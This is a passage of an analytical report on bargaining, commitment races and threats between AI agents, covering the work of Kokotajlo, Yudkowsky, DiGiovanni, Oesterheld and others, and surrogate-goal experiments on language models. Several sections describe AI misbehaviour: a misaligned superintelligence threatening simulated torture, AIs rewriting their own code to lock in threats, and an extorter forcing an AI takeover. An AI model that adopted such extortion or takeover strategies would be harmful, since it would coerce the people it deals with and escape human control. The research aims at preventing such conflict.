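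Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the payoff a player gives up for extra sophistication, divided by the chance that it fools the most naive opponents, at the level of sophistication where this ratio is smallest. For a broad class of games, they prove that an efficient outcome is stable only if the effective cost is greater than what a player could gain by departing from that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, that gain is the 2 extra points a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. If sophistication lowers a player's payoff by half a point and works one time in ten, the effective cost is 5 and cooperation can last. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 1 and cooperation breaks down.

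Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, acknowledge the problem of mimics but suggest setting it aside and looking at what people do. People refuse unfair offers and chimpanzees don't, so people seem to have evolved some way of committing to refusal. This is reasonable evidence that refusing was advantageous in the past, but not that proposers could recognise refusers. They also note that proposers who can choose their partners will prefer responders who refuse less. A visible refuser may then get no offers, just as a maker may respond to a refusal policy by taking the $10 elsewhere.

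In small groups, refusing can spread even when nobody can recognise a refuser. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, prove this for an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, one fair and one very low. Suppose six people each make one offer to each of the others. If all six yield, they all demand $9 and leave the responder $1, so each collects $45 as a proposer and $5 as a responder. If one of them becomes a refuser, that person still gets $45 from the five yielders but nothing as a responder. Each yielder now gets $9 from only four people, because the refuser rejects the low offer, plus $5 for accepting low offers, for a total of $41. The refuser has lost $5 by refusing but is still $4 ahead of everyone else.

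Selection depends on relative success, so refusers become more common. Once four of the six group members are refusers, nobody gains by demanding $9 and everyone offers an even split. With $1 offers, refusers spread in this way in any group of fewer than ten. A refuser gives up $1 for each other member of the group, but gains $9 by meeting one more yielder than a yielder does, because people don't make offers to themselves. Huck and Oechssler show that if groups always split before they reach the critical size, fair offers prevail almost all the time in the long run, however large the whole population is. Proposers still have to know how common refusers are in their group, which they consider a demanding assumption.

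### When selection makes the demands

Selection can produce both rocks and agents who refuse them. In a population of best responders and agents who always insist on $5, every bargain ends in an even split. A new $9 rock gets $9 from each best responder and nothing from the others, so it does better than average only if best responders make up more than five ninths of the population. A rock that demands almost the whole $10 needs just over half. Ellingsen's even split is therefore stable only if more than half the population insists on it, as Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) explain in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* Selection then keeps greedier agents from spreading, even though no one foresees that they will be refused.

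Dawid and Dermietzel found that the even split is less secure than this suggests. They simulated 100 agents for 50,000 rounds. The agents copied successful strategies, but one copy in a hundred was replaced by a random strategy. Almost all the agents soon demanded half when every available strategy was a fixed demand, but when they could also be best responders, the population repeatedly went through periods of disagreement and unequal demands.

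The payoffs may explain this. Best responders and agents who insist on $5 do equally well against each other, but when a random change produces a $9 rock, a best responder gets $1 from it and an insister gets nothing. Best responders can therefore become more common until there are enough of them for greedy rocks to spread. Like the refusers, the insisters protect everyone but earn less themselves.

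Some birds seem to face threats that evolved in this way. Great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and researchers have seen them destroy the nests of hosts that throw the eggs out. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, modelled how this "mafia" behaviour could evolve. In their model, non-retaliating parasites move on to another nest after a rejection, while retaliating parasites destroy the nest and come back to lay again. The table shows the share of parasite eggs that hosts accept.

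| If all hosts | Parasites that don't retaliate | Parasites that retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first egg | 100% | 100% |
| Accept only after losing a nest | 0% | 50% |
| Never accept | 0% | 0% |

Retaliation benefits a parasite only if the host rejects the first egg but accepts a later one in response to the retaliation. In the model, the populations cycle. Hosts that reject the first egg do well while few parasites retaliate, but as these hosts spread, so does retaliation. Hosts then do better to accept at once, which removes the advantage of retaliating, and the cycle starts again.

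Parasites would gain nothing from retaliating if every host always refused, but a single host can't bring this about. Abou Chakra and colleagues find that a host that gives in after losing a nest never does worse than one that always refuses, and does better if any parasites retaliate. An individual magpie should therefore treat retaliation as a natural hazard, even though parasites retaliate only because magpies in general give in. The evidence for retaliation in the wild is inconclusive, because some parasites destroy nests just to make the host start again at a more convenient time.

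A threat of this kind doesn't require animals that can learn. *An offer you cannot refuse* models a pathogen and a host whose responses are both hardwired. When the host's immune system attacks, the pathogen becomes more virulent and both die.

Whether selection counts as a maker within reach therefore depends on who is refusing. Evolved demands are like natural rocks to a single individual whom nobody can recognise in a large population, and refusing them isn't worthwhile. They are more like made rocks to someone who is seen to refuse, or who sets the policy for a large part of the population. Refusing may then be worthwhile, but only once selection has had time to act.

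### Agents that no longer serve their makers

Vengeful responders want revenge, not what selection rewards. This desire lasts only because it brings them better offers or leaves their neighbours worse off. An agent built by people can also want something its makers don't, and it may be able to pursue it without them.

Lee's post opens with a story about such an agent. In 2050, people with a friendly superintelligence simulate other ways history could have gone. In half the simulations, a misaligned superintelligence takes over the Earth to make as many paperclips as possible. It knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and it threatens to simulate and torture any observers who don't make paperclips. The people check its code and find that it would carry out the threat. It also demands that they let humanity die out, because it predicts that making paperclips and surviving will then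 seem like a reasonable compromise to them.

This story is a counterexample to Lee's own claim that trading with a created agent is really trading with its more intelligent makers. The paperclip maximiser's creators are presumably less intelligent than it is, and they lost their planet to it. Refusing its demands can't influence their decision to build it, because they never expected to gain from those demands.

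Refusing still works, because it can influence the agent directly. The agent makes the threat only because it expects people to give in, and in Lee's story it would leave alone a civilisation that had committed to refusing before running the simulation. The rock counts as made only if somebody's decision depended on your response, and here the agent itself made that decision. The agent also has its own bargaining position. The buyer's agent in Schelling's house example could rely on the buyer's money and on a court to enforce the sale, but an agent that has broken with its makers has only what it can take or earn. The makers may even help the people it threatens, for instance by explaining how to shut it down.

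A program that can't change its demands might keep asking for $9 out of every $10 and send the money to an account that nobody can open any more. Its maker expected people to yield, but no longer gains anything when they do. If you can tell that the maker has lost control, you can take the $1 without encouraging anyone to build another such program, and the program counts as a natural rock.

If you can't tell whether an agent has gone astray, makers who still collect their agents' earnings will have a reason to claim that theirs have. You then need to refuse often enough to deter those makers. But a real risk of losing control also helps deter them. Suppose a maker has a 30% chance of losing the agent and all the money it earns, and could get a sure $5 by coming in person. Even if everyone yields, a rock that demands $9 earns that maker only $6.30 on average, so you can accept its demands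 79% of the time and still make sending it unprofitable. If the risk is above 44%, the maker does better to come in person even when nobody ever refuses.

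## Does refusing such demands end the race to commit first?

The acceptance rule deters makers who learn how you respond before they choose what to send. A maker could instead fix its demand without looking at your policy and leave you to adapt. If both sides see the advantage of this, each will try to settle its own demand before it learns the other's. This is a commitment race, and a policy of refusing is one of the commitments agents might race to make.

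### Bullies and cowards

*The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that respond only to consequences as both cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning of the other's commitment. Each agent learns about the other while reasoning. The human who wrote 9 against a perfect predictor was first in this sense, even if both players wrote their numbers at the same moment.

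Kokotajlo compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do better if they pass for a long time, but each wants to end the game just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo claims that although agents weigh this gain against the value of thinking longer, they will still commit much sooner than is best for the group, and may therefore be less wise at that point than the people who built them.

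Two early commitments can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each rewrites itself to punish bullies heavily. One considers anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution a bully, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

Two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose the AIs have to divide 10 units of computing power, and the second AI can use at most 6. The Nash solution picks the split with the highest product of the two gains, which is 5 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The first AI could get 10 units and the second 6, so they receive 6.25 and 3.75, which is 62.5% of each one's maximum. If the first AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and the second uses Nash, they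 demand 6.25 and 5 units, which is more than the 10 available, and each sees the other as a bully.

Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AIs, because people can't bind themselves for life whenever they like, whereas an AI might do it by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she had no way to commit herself to it. AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people and may care less about their reputations.

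*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand it more decisions. A maker can then enter the race to commit first by giving up control of the agent, much as Schelling's board of directors gave up control by being unable to meet for several months.

People can back out of most commitments if they accept a loss. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) models bargainers who can back down but lose something when they do. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and settle later by making concessions at a loss. A race to commit between such parties wastes time and money. The war in Kokotajlo's example requires commitments that neither side can escape by accepting a loss.

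### Parfit's slave and the order of commitments

Parfit's island story, in which a man with a bomb enslaves the only other inhabitant, is an early example of such a race. Parfit points out that someone who becomes a threat-fulfiller might intend to use the disposition only in self-defence, but would be tempted to demand the largest share of whatever people produce together. The slave escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer. This works because the bomber, foolishly in Parfit's view, had never threatened to carry on regardless if the slave changed in this way. If he had bound himself to do so and the slave had known it, becoming a threat-ignorer would have been suicidal.

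Parfit calls the former slave, who dies over a coconut, "rationally irrational", since he thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but not to act as one. This verdict depends on rejecting the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make yourself believe that it is. Parfit objects that a belief's usefulness doesn't make it true. If a false theory implied that people should believe the Earth was flat, that would be no evidence about the Earth's shape.

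The same verdict applies to the bomber, who also had good reason to acquire his disposition and dies because of it. Parfit's distinction explains how two agents can each choose a sensible policy and still destroy each other, but not how they can choose compatible policies.

### Yudkowsky's answer and Wei Dai's doubt

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who, in some sense, "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Under the acceptance rule, someone who demands more than a fair share in the ultimatum game gains nothing, and committing earlier doesn't improve their odds. Yudkowsky also says that refusing doesn't lock anyone into a war, because a refuser doesn't need to look for ways to retaliate. If the AI with the Nash standard followed the acceptance rule, it would accept the demand for 6.25 units a little less than 80% of the time. The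 two AIs would then fail to reach a deal about one time in five because they disagree about fairness, but they wouldn't start a war.

Yudkowsky was especially suspicious of any argument that ends with the computationally weaker agent taking $9 and the stronger one taking $1. His work on decision theory had begun with a similar doubt that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other must defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

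Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well, but was less sure about the AIs that people will build. Experts asked for an account of rationality will offer one of the standard theories, which recommend a best response to whatever the opponent has done. These theories work well for an agent acting alone, and often among other agents too, so an AI may adopt one early. By the time it can rewrite itself into something more sophisticated, it may already be in a race to commit first.

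Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and believed that others had got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what to do in one game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai found it just as plausible that agents would keep trying to win these races by being as clever as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky conceded that there was a structural problem that nobody in the discussion knew how to resolve, and said he meant the ultimatum example to show what properties a solution should have.

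An updateless agent doesn't have to commit in advance, because it can wait for a threat and then do whatever it would have committed to if it had considered the case beforehand with its current intelligence. Kokotajlo objects that it is hard to say what this hypothetical earlier self is supposed to know. If it knows that such threats are likely whatever it does, it will decide to give in, and others will bully it. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that turn out to be stupid.

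Conditional commitments raise the same difficulty. An agent could promise to retaliate except in listed cases, but it takes time to think of the right exceptions. Meanwhile, it may realise that some opponent will threaten it regardless, and add an exception for that opponent. This is how Lee arrived at the exception for rocks whose makers were ignorant.

### The other side can refuse to adapt too

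A policy of refusing unfair demands discourages only opponents who adapt to it. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about conflict between AIs for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in reply to Kokotajlo that exploiters may decline to adapt for the same reason their targets do. Targets think that if they give way to high demands, they will keep receiving them, and exploiters likewise think that if they give way to fair-minded refusers, they will keep losing bargaining power. Both can adopt a rule against backing down and avoid learning anything that might change their minds.

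Martín Soto, who disputes that updateless decision theory solves such problems, took this further. A responder who thinks $5 is fair uses the acceptance rule to make $5 the most profitable demand. But the proposer can also adopt a rule about responders' rules, such as punishing a responder more heavily the further their idea of fairness is from the proposer's. A responder who makes a best response to that rule will change their idea of fairness. Soto saw no reason why one attempt to shape the other side's incentives should carry more weight than the other.

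Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play a game in which whoever is one level more sophisticated gets $9. He argued that sufficiently smart agents would bargain in a way that gave nobody a reason to try to get a level ahead, and would refuse an opponent who tried anyway. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could behave like this, but asked why most of them should. The wish not to reward such attempts is itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share. An AI that starts out believing that most others are simulating it and adapting to it has good reason to be stubborn. It also has little reason to test this belief, since it could lose its advantage by learning more. Soto calls such beliefs "trapped priors".

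DiGiovanni also questioned how much we can learn about bargaining from the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation stands out in that game because the players are in identical positions, but in most bargains several splits look fair. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a program could insist on a biased lottery that leaves you barely better off than mutual defection. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose it demands that you always cooperate while it defects 60% of the time. You would average 1.2 points and it would average 4.2. If you refused, you would both get 1.

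The following example, which is original to this report, illustrates how confident each side must be before refusing to adapt is worthwhile. One player considers committing to a greedy demand of d dollars out of 10, and the other considers committing to an even split. If both commit, they get nothing. A player who stays flexible gets whatever the other side's commitment leaves.

If the greedy player commits, it earns d when the opponent is flexible and nothing otherwise. Staying flexible earns it $5, so committing is better on average if the chance that the opponent is flexible is above 5/d. If the fair player commits, it earns $5 when the opponent is flexible and nothing otherwise. Staying flexible earns it 10 − d, so committing is better on average if that chance is above (10 − d)/5.

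| Greedy demand | Chance of a flexible opponent that the greedy player needs | Chance of a flexible opponent that the fair player needs |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | 80% |
| $7 | 71% | 60% |
| $8 | 63% | 40% |
| $9 | 56% | 20% |

If the greedy demand is $8 and each player thinks there is a 70% chance the other is flexible, both will commit and get nothing, even though neither miscalculated given what they believed.

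The table also shows that the fair player always needs less confidence than the greedy one, especially against extreme demands, because someone who refuses $1 has little to lose. Kokotajlo suspected that several such differences between the two sides favour fairness and cooperation, but doubted that they were enough to solve the problem.

This difference depends on disagreement costing the greedy player little. If failing to agree starts a fight that costs each player $100, both need about 96% confidence when the greedy demand is $9. If the fight costs only the fair player $100, the fair player still needs about 96%, but the greedy player needs only 56%. DiGiovanni likewise thought that an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose before it committed to harming people who refused. Such agents may be rare, but nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want.

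### Building an agent that is hard to bully

Kokotajlo suggested giving an AI a firm constraint against being exploited. A classifier would judge whether an imagined situation counts as exploitation, and the AI would avoid any action that the classifier flagged strongly enough. A clever opponent could search for a form of exploitation that the classifier missed. To prevent this, the classifier might also flag any deal found by simulating the AI and looking for loopholes. But an opponent who hid the simulation could still exploit the AI, and a clumsy classifier might make the AI reject many good deals.

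Another safeguard is to control the order in which the AI thinks about things. It could keep learning about the world and bargaining in general, but put off thinking about what particular hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain. It could also learn from history, since many cultures have had oaths that people lost status for breaking, and ideas of fairness that let strangers reach agreements without encouraging exploitation.

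Kokotajlo also expected bullying to become less attractive as more agents resisted it. Harsh commitments work well against agents that give in, but an agent that makes them among others that resist wastes its resources on fights, and the others may join forces against it. Real agents don't start out as pure consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way, and an agent that understands commitment races has a reason not to become one.

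Dai was less optimistic, because people are bad at resisting threats. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, and an AI that learns from people or defers to them may be no better. Kokotajlo answered that society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. Dai thought the danger was greater than this comparison suggests. Exploiters today have to keep their victims alive to work for them, and can't push them so far that they rebel. A superintelligent extorter could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI that serves the extorter and let it take over.

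A simpler reason for optimism is that bargaining skill may not matter much. One of Kokotajlo's readers argued that a threat can't make you give up more than you would lose if it were carried out, so a party much stronger than its opponent has little to fear from even a perfect blackmailer. Kokotajlo accepted that power may often matter more than a bargaining advantage, but replied that agents would still be under pressure to commit early.

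### Deciding to think less

If knowing less can be an advantage, an agent might try to win the race by thinking less. In 2009, Yudkowsky held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always choose to use less. Dai replied that an agent following Yudkowsky's theory couldn't always make that choice, because its decision to think less might be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same. Each would then commit in ignorance, expecting the others to adapt.

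This correlation could remove the incentive to race. Suppose two players share $10, and each can either commit to $9 at once or think first and then adapt. If both think, they split the money evenly, and if both commit, they get nothing. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Committing earns you 9(1 − r) dollars on average, and thinking earns 5r + (1 − r). Thinking is better if r is above 8/13, or about 62%. Two copies of the same program would therefore both think, but players whose choices matched only half the time would do better to commit.

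The correlation doesn't help against an opponent that never had a choice. Dai noticed that an agent known to lack computing power still seems to get the advantage of moving first. Yudkowsky suggested that such an agent might be unable to model its opponent's decision at all. But the human who wrote 9 needed to know only one general fact about the predictor, and a rock doesn't need to know anything. Yudkowsky didn't accept that the stupider player really wins, and said that agents had no reason to compete to think least. An agent can choose not to respond to actions that opponents take only to make it give in.

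Moving first isn't always an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the other's move wins, and an army benefits from knowing the enemy's plans. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure of the market price, each may prefer the other to name a figure first. An agent that habitually thought less would lose in situations like these.

Ten years later, Dai still thought correlation might offer a way out of the race to think as little as possible. But people who relied on it would have to decide how long to let their AIs think before making commitments, using arguments about correlation that nobody fully understands. Dai called this a "really hairy thing" and preferred to find out how people make progress on such questions and build an AI that could do the same.

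Waiting can also mean losing good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. For example, two countries with equal chances of developing a powerful technology might both agree to share it, but once one of them had it, that country would no longer want to sign. Both sides make such an agreement together, so it doesn't carry the same risk of collision as a demand that each fixes alone. But the chance of losing such deals is a reason not to postpone every commitment until everyone has finished thinking.

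### When both sides claim 51% of the pie

A collision between commitments need not be a disaster if the commitments provide for it. In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, Lee describes two sides who each decide how much of a pie to take without looking at the other's decision. If each claims 49%, there is no conflict, and they can use backup commitments to divide the remaining 2%.

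If each claims 51%, each follows a rule for punishing the other. It destroys whatever the other side takes above 49%, and then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. At first each side takes 50%, and the other destroys one point of it, leaving 49%. Each is now two points short of its claim, so it destroys another point of the other's share, leaving 48%. This increases the shortfall, and the shares fall to 47.5%, then 47.25%, and so on. The process ends when a share x satisfies

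x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. The two sides together lose 6% of the pie.

Lee works out only this case, but the same rule applies to any pair of equal claims. If each side claims c percent, where c is at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3c percent.

| Each side's claim | Each side's final share | Amount destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
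| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The amount destroyed is three times the overlap between the claims, so if each side claims two thirds, nothing remains. The rule therefore works well only if the two sides guess each other's claims accurately. Lee expected superintelligences to do this, because each would allow for its own biases and the other's.

The extra half point of punishment makes greedy claims risky. Without it, when you claim 51%, you destroy only what the other side takes above 49%. The other side can then claim 70% at no risk. It gets 70% if your claim is only 30%, and if your claim is 51% it gets 49%, the most it could have had anyway. With the extra punishment on both sides, a claim of 70% against your 51% leaves the other side with 28% and you with 9%. Each point it claims above 49% now reduces its share by a point. Ignoring any leftovers, claiming 70% is better for it than claiming 49%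 only if there is more than an even chance that you claimed 30%.

A harsher rule would be dangerous. If each side destroyed nine tenths of a point for every point of its shortfall instead of half a point, two claims of 51% would leave each side with 31%. If it destroyed only a tenth of a point, each would keep almost 49%. Both sides also have to follow the rule. If an opponent treats any destruction of its share as an attack and responds with everything it has, the destruction won't stop when each side is down to 47%.

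After finding the flaw in the argument about ignorant makers, Lee gave up the claim that agents can easily resist influence by refusing to simulate each other. Lee still thought the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. In 2026, Lee proposed the rule again in a comment on DiGiovanni's work, while disowning much of the rest of the old post.

### Refusing to look

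Lee's original solution relied on both sides staying ignorant of each other until they had committed. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate, but Lee saw neither deadline as urgent.

One of Kokotajlo's readers made a similar suggestion about Chicken. A driver who wears a blindfold can't see whether the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so throwing it out achieves nothing. To reduce the risk of a crash, the blindfolded driver could add a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold is a kind of commitment, because it forces the driver to act on earlier beliefs and leaves the other driver to adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

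It might be better to build an agent that can safely learn about other agents. In a later exchange with Soto, another forum writer proposed that no information should be able to harm a well-designed agent. Learning that the other driver will go straight doesn't force you to swerve, and you can still go straight often enough to make them regret their commitment. Soto thought only a completely updateless agent could guarantee that information would never harm it. Such an agent would judge every policy by its initial beliefs, which would leave out too much in a world full of other complicated agents. But Soto allowed that many realistic agents might feel safe enough to learn about each other and reach an agreement.

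DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes the problem more generally. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually chooses a program to bargain on its behalf, and each program can respond to the other. Before choosing, each AI can make partial commitments, such as never accepting less than half or handing its decisions to a successor with particular values. It can also gather information about the other side's commitments, refuse to receive it, or spend more time preparing. Bargaining ends when the programs agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. If the demands are incompatible, each AI does what it said it would do if the talks failed.

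These programs can be much more flexible than a rock. In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they can't agree. It would split evenly with a program that demanded half, but would still fight one that accepted no less than 70%. The model leaves out reputation, private information and the choices of human developers, so it can't show how often such fights would happen.

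In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a follow-up from the same year, DiGiovanni asks why AIs with such flexible programs wouldn't always make compatible demands. Bob could look at Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice can foresee this, so she has a reason to write a program that demands more if Bob has looked, because someone who looks first is probably planning to adapt. If she can't write such a program, she could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he visits it.

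Bob therefore has to choose between a smaller guaranteed share and a gamble on a larger one. For example, suppose looking guarantees him 30% of the resource, while demanding half without looking gets him 50% if Alice's demand is compatible and nothing if it isn't. He does better on average by not looking if the chance of compatible demands is above 60%.

Bob could also commit, without looking at Alice's program, to one that lowers its demands whenever they clash with hers. This fails for the same reason. Alice's program could demand more from any program that makes such concessions.

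They also can't rely on thinking alike. If Alice and Bob had nearly identical decision procedures, each could treat its own choice as settling the other's, and both would choose a fair demand. But agents with the same decision theory can still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other or take different shortcuts in their calculations. With the $9 demand used earlier, their similarity would stop them racing only if their choices matched more than 62% of the time.

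Economists usually assume that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks this assumption hides the problem, since agents may have good reason not to learn enough about each other to get there. Past behaviour might help them predict each other, but an agent's record in small disputes may be a poor guide to what it will do in a much larger one, especially if its beliefs have changed since. Each agent could also ask what it would do in the other's place, but this works best between agents that already reason in very similar ways.

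DiGiovanni avoids describing the agents as trying to "move first" or to escape being "exploited", because these phrases don't explain why an agent would expect a particular commitment to turn out well. Bob may have good reason to hide from Alice's demands, for instance, but he shouldn't necessarily ignore every offer she makes, since some might reduce the damage from a conflict without weakening his position.

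The argument shows that intelligence, the ability to make credible promises and a willingness to refuse unfair demands don't guarantee that two agents' demands will be compatible. It doesn't show that conflict is inevitable or that risking it would be rational. DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, wiser AIs and have developers concentrate on putting safe Pareto improvements in place before any AI makes a commitment it can't undo.

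## Can makers build agents that lose less when threats are carried out?

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. The agents may still make incompatible demands, but the resulting conflict does less damage. Most of these changes require both makers to act together, but one maker can attempt the simplest one on their own.

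### Threatening to make a platinum sphere

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that nobody had any reason to care about before. For example, the agent might care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill people unless the agent paid could now threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent still loses the money if it pays, but if it refuses, the threatener makes a sphere and nobody dies. The goal is so specific because such spheres don't occur by chance, so the agent won't neglect its other work to prevent them.

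Suppose Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys Bob's $10,000. Bob could lose less by handing his money to an AI agent that treats Alice burning $500 of her own cash, which would leave Bob's money intact, as exactly as bad as her pressing the button. Suppose she demands $1,000 and the agent pays half the time.

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
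|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| The agent refuses | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice −$500, Bob $0 |
| Average | Alice +$250, Bob −$5,500 | Alice +$250, Bob −$500 |

Bob saves $5,000 on average and Alice loses nothing. A policy of refusing all threats would have hurt Alice, and Baumann worries that threateners might punish agents for adopting such policies. Bob also doesn't have to work out how likely Alice was to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

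But Alice has no reason to prefer burning the money and might press the button anyway. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) therefore proposes making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If the agent responds to a threat to burn $490 as it would to a threat to press the button, Alice averages $255 by threatening to burn money and $250 by threatening to press the button.

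### Teaching a language model to fear a bonfire

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this behaviour into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A model succeeds if it gives in to the threat to burn money as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary threat.

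Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked much better. A three-step procedure also did much better. The model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh session that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh session matters because a model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the threat was harmless.

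The researchers also tested the models in 1,216 situations where money might burn for other reasons. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour there by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and some had to be corrected for odd habits like this first. The experiment also tested only the target's behavior, and nobody has yet shown that a threatener would choose the bonfire.

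### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country chooses whether to raise an army or send only its leader, and whether to demand the desert or refrain. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the Demand Game, but it is different from the demand game over $10. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

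| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: leader, demand | Bobbesia: leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Leader, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both do it. Each then hopes to demand the desert while the other doesn't. If both demand it, they fight a war and each loses 3 points. The two parliaments don't know how to choose, so they leave the decision to expert commissions.

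Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that each parliament forbid its commission to raise an army and reward the commission as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as a war. The instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, as with the programs that read each other's code. Otherwise, the commission raises an army and demands the desert.

The commissions now face the old problem with new labels. If they handle it in the same way, each possible outcome changes as follows.

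| What the commissions decide | Payoffs under the old instructions | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instruction removes only the war. If Aliceland is certain that Bobbesia will yield, it loses nothing by giving the instruction, and the same is true of Bobbesia. A country that certain would reject a coin toss for the desert, because it would average only 1 point instead of getting 2. If both commissions demand the desert one time in four, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. But neither parliament needs to believe that figure, or agree with the other about who should yield, to give the instruction.

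The commissions must keep treating the clash as a war, though it no longer is one. If they valued it at its true 1 point, each would always demand the desert. Demanding would earn 1 instead of 0 against a country that also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 against one that doesn't. Both countries would then get 1, and a country that would otherwise have won 2 would be worse off for having agreed.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, that removing such options doesn't affect their choice, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because labels and context can influence people. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that drivers may be admired for playing Chicken because the danger is real, so a safe version may not offer the same reward.

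Sometimes one maker can produce the improvement alone. In another of their examples, one player's robot is tempted to steal a shared resource, so the other player's robot guards it closely, slowing both robots down. The first player can bind its robot not to steal and have it choose between two projects the same way it would have while stealing. The other robot then relaxes, and both players gain at least 1 point whichever projects the robots choose. The first player might do even better by binding its robot to the project that player prefers, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may be committed to resisting tricks that leave it worse off, which would make the mutual improvement safer.

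### When there is no harmless substitute

The desert game includes a harmless version of the war, but many games do not. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players write down their moves instead of making them. The players first commit to what they will do for each pair of written moves. They can also pay each other, burn money or sell a bet to an outsider.

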